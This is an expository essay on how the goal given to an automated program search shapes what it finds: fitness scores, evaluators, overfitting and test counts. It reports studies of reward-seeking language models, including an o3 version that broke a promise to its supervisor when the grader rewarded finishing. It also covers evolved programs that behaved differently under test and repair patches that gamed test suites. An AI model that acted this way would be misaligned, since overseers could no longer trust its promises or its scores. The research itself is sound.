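Experiments on these questions come mostly from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it learned to follow a partner that did this perfectly. When it was given a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and lost points.

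Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in the new situation but heads for the wrong outcome. The reward was correct in both experiments, so the score did not cause the failure. However, neither experiment shows that the agent planned. "Run right" may have been a simple rule, like the second program in the maze.

More varied training works against programs that head for red or run to the right, but not against one whose target is the score itself. A fifth program for the maze could work out what the evaluator rewards and do that. It would go to the blue door as readily as to the red one, and no new maze would expose it as long as the evaluator scored that maze correctly.

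In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its answers. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

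Such examples are easy to pick out and hard to count, so they changed the models' beliefs and measured the effect. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain way of writing loops in Python, while the company's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write code. If F is the first way of writing loops, the measure is

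grader gap = share of F when the grader prefers it − share of F when the leadership prefers it

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and one that sides with the leadership has a negative gap. A model that learns only that graders like F might use F more because the documents keep mentioning it, or because it infers that users like it too. Naming two opposed parties deals with this problem.

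The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other pairs of parties stayed fairly flat. They then tried a more serious choice. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

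| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore very honest when it believed that honesty earned the reward, and it would have scored very well on a test with an honest grader.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy most strongly favored the party it had been trained to please. Another copy of the model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had a grader gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original model.

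The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it doesn't show that it always will. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. In o3, the strength of the trend varied from test to test, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that a released model would normally get.

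### How traits spread when nobody scores them

Nobody rewarded o3 for having beliefs about graders, but the covariance equation for bloat explains how an unrewarded trait can spread if it correlates with fitness. The general form of this equation, which biologists call the Price equation, applies to any trait, provided that variation does not itself raise or lower the trait on average.

For example, suppose 20% of candidates head for red and score 6 on average, while the rest average 5. The overall average is then 5.2. If a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, red-seekers make up 0.2 × 6/5.2, or about 23%, of the parents. Selection has favoured heading for red, although the fitness function does not measure colour.

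*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to follow such traits in language models during reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related formula from population genetics to predict how much each part of the reward will rise. The formula combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward. The developers fitted one constant on a single run, then used the formula to predict gains across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79.

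*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model makes 100,000 attempts spread evenly over its tasks, a trick that works on only one task can earn reward at most 10,000 times when there are ten tasks, and at most 100 times when there are 1,000. A strategy that works on every task can earn reward 100,000 times in either case.

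*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward becomes dominant by the end with enough variety in training, even if it is very rare at the start.

Varied tests weed out an agent that just runs to the right, but the general programs that survive include both one that does what the designer wants and one that does whatever earns the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that selection could also favour aims other than reward on the current task. For instance, a model might pursue the credit that training gives to a single action.

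### Evolved expressions and evolved agents

Part of this carries over to evolutionary search. The Price equation describes any process in which better-scoring candidates contribute more to the next generation. Lee Altenberg applied it to genetic algorithms in 1995. Traits that nobody scores can therefore spread in genetic programming too, as inactive code does, and varied test cases should favour general programs over narrow ones.

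Reward-seeking requires a program that can represent its grader. Before reinforcement learning, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text, including text about tests and how people grade them, while a random program tree has no such background. The program that computes x² + x + 1 compares no alternatives and contains no target, so it can give the wrong output for a given x, but it has no goal that could differ from the designer's.

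A small expression can still set the goal of a larger system. The formula that AlphaEvolve evolved for Google's data centres pursues no goal by itself, but the scheduler's hand-written search uses it to choose between machines. If the formula favoured the wrong machines, the scheduler would pick them, though engineers could find the reason by reading the formula.

The question applies fully to evolved agents such as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the language model that each candidate calls can plan and can reason about how someone will check its work. Evolution changes only the code around the model, but that code influences what the model attends to. Selection could favour changes that direct the model towards passing the benchmark's tests rather than fixing the user's software, since both earn the same score on most tasks. Reading the evolved code might not reveal this, because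 much of the agent's behaviour comes from the model. Someone could test for it by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method, giving two copies of the agent opposite beliefs about its grader and comparing their work. It would be easiest to put those beliefs in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test, which is why Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through training.

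## What a specification of a goal must contain

Any evolved program can go wrong if the designer leaves something out of the goal, even though most have no beliefs about their evaluator. Koza and Poli write that the fitness function "specifies what needs to be done". The same is true of code evolution, where a user may describe the task to the language model in plain English, but selection depends only on the score. The evaluator therefore implicitly defines the objective, as *DeltaEvolve* (2026) notes.

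A fitness function alone rarely covers everything the user wants. A full specification has six parts:

1. The inputs that matter, and how often each kind occurs.
2. The relation that must hold between each input and the program's output.
3. Constraints on validity (which outputs are legal answers at all), on resources such as time and memory, and on side effects, meaning anything the program changes besides producing its output.
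4. A graded score, which ranks unsuccessful programs as well as successful ones.
5. An evaluator that the candidate cannot alter.
6. An acceptance rule, which decides whether the best program is good enough to use. A run returns its best program even if none of its programs works.

### A sorting program, one condition at a time

Suppose the task is to evolve a program that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. An obvious score is the number of pairs in the output in which the larger number comes first. The list 3, 1, 2 has two such pairs and a sorted list has none, so zero is a perfect score.

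An empty list has no pairs, so a program that always returns one also gets a perfect score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that this happened when researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried the bug-repair system GenProg on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time.

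The table adds the missing conditions one at a time. Each wrong program meets all the conditions above its own row.

| Condition | Wrong program that it removes |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Returns the list unchanged |
| The output has as many numbers as the input | Returns an empty list |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | Returns a row of zeros |
| Each number occurs as often in the output as in the input | Repeats the first number until the list is full |
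| The test lists include long ones | Sorts the first three numbers and ignores the rest |
| The program finishes within a second | Shuffles the list until it happens to be in order |
| The evaluator compares the output with its own copy of the input | Empties the input list and returns it |
| The program changes nothing else | Sorts the list and deletes a file |

The first four rows state how the output must relate to the input. Two of them would be enough: the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain each number as often as the input does. The second requirement already ensures that the output has the right length and contains no numbers missing from the input. Together, the two allow exactly one correct output for every input.

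The row about long lists concerns the choice of inputs, but how often each kind of input occurs also matters, even when the search is choosing between correct programs. Insertion sort, which moves each number back to its place among the earlier ones, makes about 1,000 comparisons for 1,000 numbers that are already in order, but about 250,000 if the order is random. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of the list and then merges them, makes about 5,000 to 9,000 in either case. Which is faster on average therefore depends on how many of the lists are nearly sorted.

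The FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, gives a practical example. FunSearch evolved rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. On one standard set of problems, its rule used 5.3% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the usual "best fit" rule used 5.8% more. When the item sizes followed a distribution common in real scheduling problems, a rule evolved for that distribution used only 0.7% more, against 4.0% for best fit. The choice of inputs therefore affected both which rule evolved and how much it improved on the old one. (How many test inputs are enough is a separate question.)

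A program that sorts by shuffling at random until the list is in order would need an average of 3.6 million attempts for ten different numbers and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. A time limit excludes this program only if the evaluator measures the right quantity and takes the measurement itself. GenProg once got around a limit on processor time with programs that slept forever, and in *Vulcan* (2025), candidates under-reported their memory use.

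Constraints can also change the best answer. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used OpenEvolve to find an order for database transactions that would finish them fastest. When the scheduler had to work quickly and could not know in advance which data each transaction would touch, OpenEvolve only matched the best known method. Without those constraints, it found a method that cut the total time by 60%. The new method is useful for transactions that arrive in batches, but someone who had left out the constraints by mistake would have ended up with a program that could not run on a live database.

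The row about the evaluator's own copy addresses another way for an empty list to pass. In Python, for example, a function that receives a list can change the original. If a candidate empties the list and returns it, the evaluator compares an empty output with an input that is now empty too, and every check passes even though the candidate has not changed the evaluator's code. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function either, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes a user's account of a candidate that created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. An evaluator is safe only if candidates control nothing it relies on, including its data, its clock and the functions it calls.

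The acceptance rule depends on what the program is for. In Koza and Poli's worked example, the run stops when the error falls below 0.01, which is reasonable for fitting a curve. A sorting program that averages 0.01 out-of-order pairs per list could still get one list in a hundred wrong, so the rule should require zero errors on lists that the search has not used.

For some programs, the rule can be a mathematical proof that the program is correct for every input. *Formal verification: the ultimate fitness function* recommends combining evolutionary search with such proofs, citing CryptOpt, which searches for fast cryptographic code. But a proof covers only the conditions that someone wrote down. If the only condition for a sorting program is that its output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct.

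### How people find the missing conditions

The conditions in the table are easy to list because sorting is familiar. In less familiar tasks, people often discover a condition only when a program violates it. Cheng and colleagues evolved a program to divide work among the "experts" of a language model, which are parts that each handle some of the input. One candidate balanced the load very well by giving 97% of the experts no weight, which, as with the empty list, made the task easier by leaving most of it out. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must have at least one working copy.

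Experts often don't write down what seems obvious to them. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met its formal requirements and performed twice as well as earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Bäuerle and colleagues observed 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They started with a rough description, tested the evaluator on a few programs, ran a short search, looked at what the search had exploited, and revised the specification before committing to a run of several days. They also learned about the problem this way, so the final specification was partly a product of the search. This approach works well when a bad result wastes only computing time, but less well when a missing condition would show up only after people had started using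 the program.

### Sound, attainable and graded scores

A score is sound if every program with the best possible score does the task. It is attainable if the search has a realistic chance of reaching such a program. It is graded if programs with better scores usually need fewer further changes to succeed.

Counting out-of-order pairs is graded for programs that keep all the numbers, but it isn't sound, because a program that returns an empty list gets a perfect score. Scoring a program 1 if it sorts every test list correctly and 0 otherwise is sound as far as the tests go, but it isn't graded. Nearly all early programs score 0, so selection has no basis for choosing among them, and the search may never find a program that scores 1.

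One can try to combine the two by adding a penalty p for every number missing from the output or that does not belong in it. The table shows the results for the input 9, 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Output | Out-of-order pairs | Numbers missing | Score if p = 1 | Score if p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 9, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
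| (empty) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the correct output scores zero under either penalty, so both scores are sound for this input. With p = 1, however, discarding the 9 improves the score from 4 to 1, while moving it one place towards its proper position improves it only to 3. Selection would favour programs that discard misplaced numbers, so the score is deceptive. With p = 5, discarding a number never improves the score, because each number belongs to only four pairs.

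But a larger penalty meant to discourage bad programs can also eliminate promising ones. A program that returns only the smallest number may be close to a solution, since repeating that step on the remaining numbers would sort the list. With p = 1 it ties with the unchanged list, but with p = 5 it scores 20 and selection will probably discard it.

The same conflict comes up in research mathematics. A user in Bäuerle and colleagues' study wanted to cut all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat slices) as possible. The search stalled because the score only counted hyperplanes, so it didn't measure whether a new idea was getting closer. The natural partial score was the share of edges cut, but the user warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". Hyperplanes that miss only a few edges may look nothing like a complete solution. The AlphaEvolve team suggested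 a partial score with a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but still favor complete ones.

Sometimes simple arithmetic can guarantee soundness. For a problem about choosing as many whole numbers from 1 to N as possible so that no pair breaks a certain rule, Georgiev and colleagues used, in effect,

score = (how many numbers are chosen) / N − (how many pairs break the rule)

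The first term is at most 1, and every bad pair subtracts 1, so only a valid set can score above zero. Invalid sets with fewer bad pairs score higher, which guides the search toward valid ones.

Resource limits can be graded as well. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead of zero, because they may contain good ideas. In one run, a candidate exceeded the 600-second limit, but a repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. They also recommend scores that don't depend on luck. In a network simulation where data transfers started at slightly random times, one of their three systems rejected 89% to 97% of new programs, partly because it compared noisy scores. Using the median of several evaluations makes such mistakes less likely.

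Good partial scores do not guarantee that the goal can be reached. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to place 17 points so that no six of them form a convex hexagon (one without dents), and scored each arrangement by the number of such hexagons. AlphaEvolve got the number down to one. Reaching zero was impossible, because mathematicians had already proved that 17 points always contain at least one such hexagon if no three of the points lie on a line.

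A goal can sometimes be met even when its score is only pass or fail. In 2023, FunSearch's developers put theorem proving outside its scope because they saw no way to give partial credit for an unfinished proof. By contrast, when the task is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, the number satisfied is a natural score. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs and gives no partial credit. Still, AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, has written complete proofs that a checker accepted, including one for a construction that AlphaEvolve had found. Whether a goal can be met depends on the quality of the proposed candidates as well as on the score.

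### Seven touching cylinders

Counting touching pairs was also a poor score for the cylinder problem mentioned earlier, which asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are a distance of 2 apart. Georgiev and colleagues therefore minimised

loss = sum over all pairs of (2 − distance between the two axes)²

If two axes move from 2.5 to 2.1 apart, that pair's share of the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.01. A count of touching pairs would not show this progress. It would also need a tolerance, because a computed distance is almost never exactly 2, and with a tolerance, cylinders separated by a tiny gap would count as touching.

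AlphaEvolve reduced the loss to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. That still allows a gap of about three trillionths of a radius, so the result is not a solution by itself. The acceptance rule must also require a separate proof that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Another team had already proved this for seven cylinders, using about four months of computing for one arrangement and one month for another.

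Numerical errors in the evaluator could give nearly parallel cylinders falsely good distance scores, so the evaluator also checked that all contacts occurred inside a cube with sides of length 100.

For eight cylinders, the loss never fell below 0.003. This may be because there are more conditions to satisfy than numbers to adjust. After fixing the position of the whole arrangement, seven cylinders have 22 adjustable numbers and 21 conditions, one for each pair, while eight cylinders have 26 adjustable numbers and 28 conditions. This makes a solution for eight unlikely, but neither the count nor the failed search proves that there isn't one.

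### Goals that a test run cannot score

In all the examples so far, an evaluator can run a candidate and immediately measure the result. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes which problems in computer systems suit automated search. The change should affect a small, separate part of the system. The evaluator should reliably determine which of two candidates is better and whether both still give correct results. Each evaluation should also be fast and cheap.

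A load balancer, which distributes requests among copies of the same service, meets all these conditions. It is easy to measure how evenly it spreads the work, and every copy gives the same answer. Rewriting database queries is harder to evaluate, because no general method can check whether two arbitrary queries always return the same results. Neural network compression is slow to evaluate. In one of the case studies a cycle could take over 12 hours, and a thousand cycles of that length, run in sequence, would take more than 500 days.

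The condition about small changes reflects the limits of language models in 2025. Better models relax it, but they don't automatically supply a missing measurement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise recommends AlphaEvolve for AI safety problems that researchers can frame as optimising one or more numbers. Three kinds of goal are hard to frame this way.

#### Outcomes that appear late

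Suppose the goal is a maintenance schedule that keeps a bridge safe for 50 years. The relation between input and output is clear, and counting failures over that period would be a sound score. But the specification lacks an evaluator that finishes in time, since testing one generation of schedules would take 50 years.

The usual substitute is a proxy, such as a simulation or an early sign of damage. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing in stages, as AlphaEvolve does, starting with a rough model and running only a few candidates on the real system. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that evolves the proxies. A language model writes programs that predict how good a candidate will be, and the system fits their parameters to the real outcomes seen so far. It keeps or drops each proxy based partly on how well that proxy ranks candidates with known outcomes.

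Learning a proxy from real tests reduces how many are needed but still requires some, and no bridge maintenance schedule would have a 50-year result to learn from. A proxy is most reliable for candidates like those already tested, but the search looks for new ones. A proxy that counts visible cracks, for example, may work well until the search finds a schedule that paints over them.

#### Human judgement

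A program that writes clear explanations can be tested in seconds, but nobody can write down exactly what makes an explanation clear. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the check has little noise, and it can rank solutions by quality. Human judgement often lacks several of these. A person who spent ten seconds on each candidate would need 139 hours for a run of 50 generations with 1,000 candidates each, and other readers might disagree with the scores.

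A language model can judge much faster, but someone still has to establish that its judgements are right. *VeriEvolve* (2026) notes that several systems improve their own evaluators during the search, but that each still depends on an outside check, such as a benchmark, a formal verifier or a person. It also warns that a model's judgement of a text cannot establish that every required condition holds. An agent might write a convincing confirmation of a flight that it never booked. Code that looks up the booking would catch this, but such checks take work. Experts spent several hours on each task and its checks for one benchmark of tool-using agents.

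Even when everything is measurable, someone has to decide how much each measurement matters. Cheng and colleagues had trouble deciding how to weigh an even load against a short running time. Suppose program A scores 0.9 for balance and 0.5 for speed, while program B scores 0.8 for both. A wins only if balance counts for more than 75% of the total, so an evaluator that measures both qualities perfectly can still select the wrong program if the weights are poorly chosen. The researchers propose showing people pairs of solutions and inferring the weights from their choices. This would help people who can recognise the better program but can't express their preference as a number. The inferred weights could still be wrong for trade-offs unlike the ones people were shown.

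#### Actions that change what the test measures

Last year's recorded prices are a fair test of a trading program that buys a few shares, but not of one that buys millions, because its own orders would have raised the price. In that case the specification lacks a fixed set of inputs, since the program's actions would determine some of them. A better evaluator would have to simulate how other traders respond, and those traders may also change their strategies once the program is in use.

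Competitive games have a similar problem. *CATArena* (2025) scores a program in a competitive task by its win rate against programs written by other agents. An unchanged program can score worse in a later round because its opponents have improved. Testing against a fixed set of opponents would make the scores comparable, but it would favour programs that beat only those opponents.

Candidates can adapt to the test itself and behave differently under it, as the late version of o3 described in the previous section did. Much simpler programs can do this too. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tested every mutant of a self-copying program in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. Making the inputs look like those of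 the normal environment helped only partly. Ofria solved the problem by measuring the copying rate in the normal environment, where a program could lower its measured rate only by actually copying itself more slowly.

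## Programs that pass the tests and fail on new inputs

An evaluator that measures the right thing and scores every output correctly can still select a bad program, because it runs each candidate on a limited number of inputs. The program may overfit, meaning it does well on the test cases but badly on other inputs of the same kind.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs it will receive in use, and each test case is drawn independently at random from those inputs. The program passes each test with probability 1 − ε, so it passes all n tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests in a set of 100.

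A search raises the risk, because it goes through many programs and returns one that passed. If it could return any of N programs, the chance that at least one program with an error rate of ε or more passes all n tests is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

chance that some bad program passes ≤ N(1 − ε)ⁿ

To keep this below an acceptable risk δ, the number of tests has to be at least

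n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln(1 − ε))

For the 6.8 × 10²⁰ trees with 31 nodes, an error rate of 1% and a risk of 1%, n is (47.97 + 4.61) / 0.01005, or about 5,230. The table gives n for other program spaces at the same error rate and risk.

| What the search could return | Number of programs | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One program, fixed before anyone draws the tests | 1 | 459 |
| Any tree of seven nodes or fewer | 5,394 | 1,314 |
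| Any tree of 31 nodes | 6.8 × 10²⁰ | 5,232 |
| Any text of 10,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 5.5 million |

The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of N, the number of candidate programs, so going from one program to 6.8 × 10²⁰ requires only about eleven times as many tests. The allowed error rate matters more. If it is one input in a million, the 31-node trees need about 53 million tests. Even then, the program that passes may have errors, because a test can show that a program is wrong but never that it is right (Nafis, 2026, *Decided or Open?*).

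The bound covers every program in the space, so it holds no matter how the search chooses among them. But the tests must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the program will get in use. If users have longer lists than the testers did, the bound guarantees nothing about those lists, however many tests the program passed.

When these assumptions hold, the bound overstates how many tests are needed. It counts programs with identical outputs separately, although they pass or fail together. There are 6.4 × 10¹³ of the six-instruction Boolean lists described earlier, but they compute at most 256 functions, and counting functions instead of programs lowers the requirement from about 3,620 tests to 1,010. In practice, one would test all eight possible inputs. The bound also treats every bad program as wrong on just 1% of inputs, when most are far worse. If all the bad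 31-node trees were wrong on half of the inputs, 76 tests would be enough. Finally, the bound covers every possible program, while a run of 50,000 evaluations tries very few of them. N still can't be set to 50,000, because the test results influence which programs the search tries.

### What GenProg repaired

Automatic bug repair has the longest record of overfitting in practice. GenProg uses genetic programming to search for a list of edits that fixes a faulty program. Each edit deletes, inserts or swaps statements, and all inserted code comes from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg scores each candidate list by a weighted count of the tests that the edited program passes. The test suite includes at least one test that exposes the bug.

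In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output on every test, and correct if it removed the bug. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch was plausible. GenProg had accepted those patches because the test scripts contained errors, which is a different problem from having too few tests. Of the other 18 bugs, only two had a correct patch, and the remaining 16 are cases of overfitting.

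Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. The image library libtiff, for example, had a safety check that sometimes stopped the program when it shouldn't. The tests included a case where the check stopped the program by mistake but none where it needed to stop it, so GenProg's patches removed the check. This reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three bugs and plausible ones for 27, more than GenProg in both cases. They concluded that tests good enough for human developers, who know what the software is for, may not be good enough for an automatic search.

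Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting on 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a first course in C. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment, and a tool generated the other from a correct solution. Using the instructor's tests, GenProg found a patch for 60% of the programs that failed at least one of them. The median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. GenProg's patches were worse when it had only a quarter of the instructor's tests.

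This is not surprising, because the instructor had written only six to nine tests per program. A program that is wrong on 30% of inputs passes seven random tests about 8% of the time, and a search can easily try dozens of such programs. The students also overfit, even though they saw only how many tests they had passed. GenProg did no worse than they did.

### Patches from language models

Unlike GenProg, a language model can read the bug report, but its patches still overfit. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used 449 real issues from Python projects. One system wrote a patch for each issue, another wrote a test, and neither had access to the developers' tests for the fix. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the developers' tests. With GPT-4o, the share that failed was 33.0%.

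The researchers then let the model revise the patches that had failed the generated tests. With Claude, 22 more patches passed, but 14 of them failed the developers' tests. Telling the model only whether its patch had passed helped only slightly, as 8 of the 14 newly passing patches still failed the developers' tests. Some of these failures came from errors in the generated tests, and the researchers did not separate them from failures caused by the model fitting its patches to the tests.

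The developers' tests have gaps too. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading coding agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the program had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, so they missed that 25 patches would fail if the password were a number.

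A stricter test can also reject a good patch, for example by demanding the exact wording of an error message. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, note that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks for reasons like this. Wu, Feng and colleagues also audited a study in which people inspected 77 patches that behaved suspiciously and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. How much the original tests overstate agents' scores is therefore in dispute. Yu and colleagues' tests lowered the scores by 14.6 percentage points on average, while *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an average overstatement of 6.2 points.

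Tests catch most bad patches. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), only 16% of the faulty repairs that language models produced were overfitting patches, which pass the tests but are still wrong. These are the faulty patches that a search guided by tests will return.

### Why the luckiest candidate wins

Too few tests cause another kind of error when a program's score varies from run to run. Gideoni and colleagues found this in automated searches for agent programs, which could make up to ten calls to the language model GPT-4.1 nano to answer each question. The searches scored each program on three passes through the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the researchers tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

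Researchers compared ADAS and ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling. The winning programs from all three methods lost more than 10% in accuracy on new questions from 2025. They ended up less accurate than a simple majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the majority vote lost only about 5%. The winning programs also did worse on the original 2024 questions when the researchers ran each program ten times, so the new questions can't explain the whole drop.

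A program's measured score depends partly on luck, so choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as ability. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score (the typical size of its random error) to half a percentage point would take more than 60 passes. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for three passes. If 50 equally good programs are scored with errors of that size, the highest score will be about five points too high on average. Luck alone could therefore explain much of the difference between the winners' losses and the majority vote's.

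If the programs do differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real. When ability and luck both follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations S and L,

expected real lead = measured lead × S² / (S² + L²)

Suppose the winner scores eight points above the average candidate. If ability and luck vary equally, its true lead is four points on average. If the standard deviation of luck is twice that of ability, the true lead averages 1.6 points. Trying more candidates increases the measured lead, but the fraction due to luck stays the same.

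Running each program more often would help, but scoring one agent program already costs $1 to $10, and 60 passes would cost 20 times as much as three. Gideoni and colleagues recommend scoring every program roughly and rerunning only the top 20%, which costs about half as much as scoring them all thoroughly. With this procedure and a more robust way of comparing scores, independent sampling found a program about as good as a majority vote of ten answers.

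### Keeping some tests back

Running the finished program on tests kept out of the search can reveal overfitting. By the bound above, 459 random tests are enough to keep the chance that a program with an error rate of 1% or more passes them all below 1%. If someone tries 20 finished programs and uses whichever one passes, they need 757 tests.

Held-out tests can't guide the search, which is a drawback when correct answers are hard to obtain. They also stop being independent once anyone acts on the results. A developer who changes the settings and repeats the search until a program passes has made the held-out tests part of the search. Wu and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to record which tests influenced the choice of a patch.

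Held-out tests from the same source also tend to have the same gaps. A hundred more text passwords would not have exposed the faulty patches in the database task. When a program fails a held-out test, the developer learns that it is bad but still has to find a better one.

### Searching for the input that fails

Random tests rarely catch a failure that occurs on only a few inputs. If the specification is precise enough for a computer to analyze, a checker can look directly for an input on which a program violates it. Counterexample-driven genetic programming runs such a checker on each candidate that passes all the current tests. If the checker finds a failing input, that input becomes a new test and the search continues. If it proves that none exists, the search returns the program.

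Suppose the task is to return the larger of two whole numbers a and b, and the search starts with the tests (3, 1) and (5, 2). A run might go like this:

| Candidate that passes all tests so far | Counterexample (a, b) |
|---|---|
| a | (0, 1) |
| if a < 1 then b, else a | (1, 2) |
| if a < b then b, else a | none exists |

Four tests and one proof establish that the last program is right for every pair of whole numbers. Without the proof, we could infer little about its error rate from the four tests, because the bound applies to random tests, not to inputs chosen to make particular programs fail.

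The method needs a formal specification, which most software lacks, and a checker that can decide in reasonable time whether a program meets it, which is hard for programs with loops. Yu and colleagues use a similar method that doesn't need a formal specification. A language model generates plausible but wrong patches, three models vote on whether each patch is wrong, and another step generates tests to catch the wrong patches that the existing tests missed. However, the models' votes can be mistaken.

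Adding counterexamples removes wrong programs, but it doesn't help the search find a correct one. Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with new tests that exposed its bad patches. It produced new patches for two bugs, and these were also wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches, which is still better than producing one that opens a security hole. They suggest that GenProg could build few correct fixes. Another system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have built only three of those. The score also gave little guidance, since the faulty program usually passed every test but one.

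Extra tests also take time to run. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which larger test sets reduced overfitting but sometimes also reduced the number of correct fixes, because the repair system had less time to try other candidates.

### One construction for many primes

In mathematics, a program often has to work for infinitely many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The sets lie in a p × p × p grid with wraparound arithmetic, where p is a prime. A program that found a small set for one prime might not work for the next, so each candidate program had to construct sets for many large primes, and its score was the average size of those sets relative to the grid.

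For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. When p is 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The first two terms match the best earlier result, so the improvement is small.

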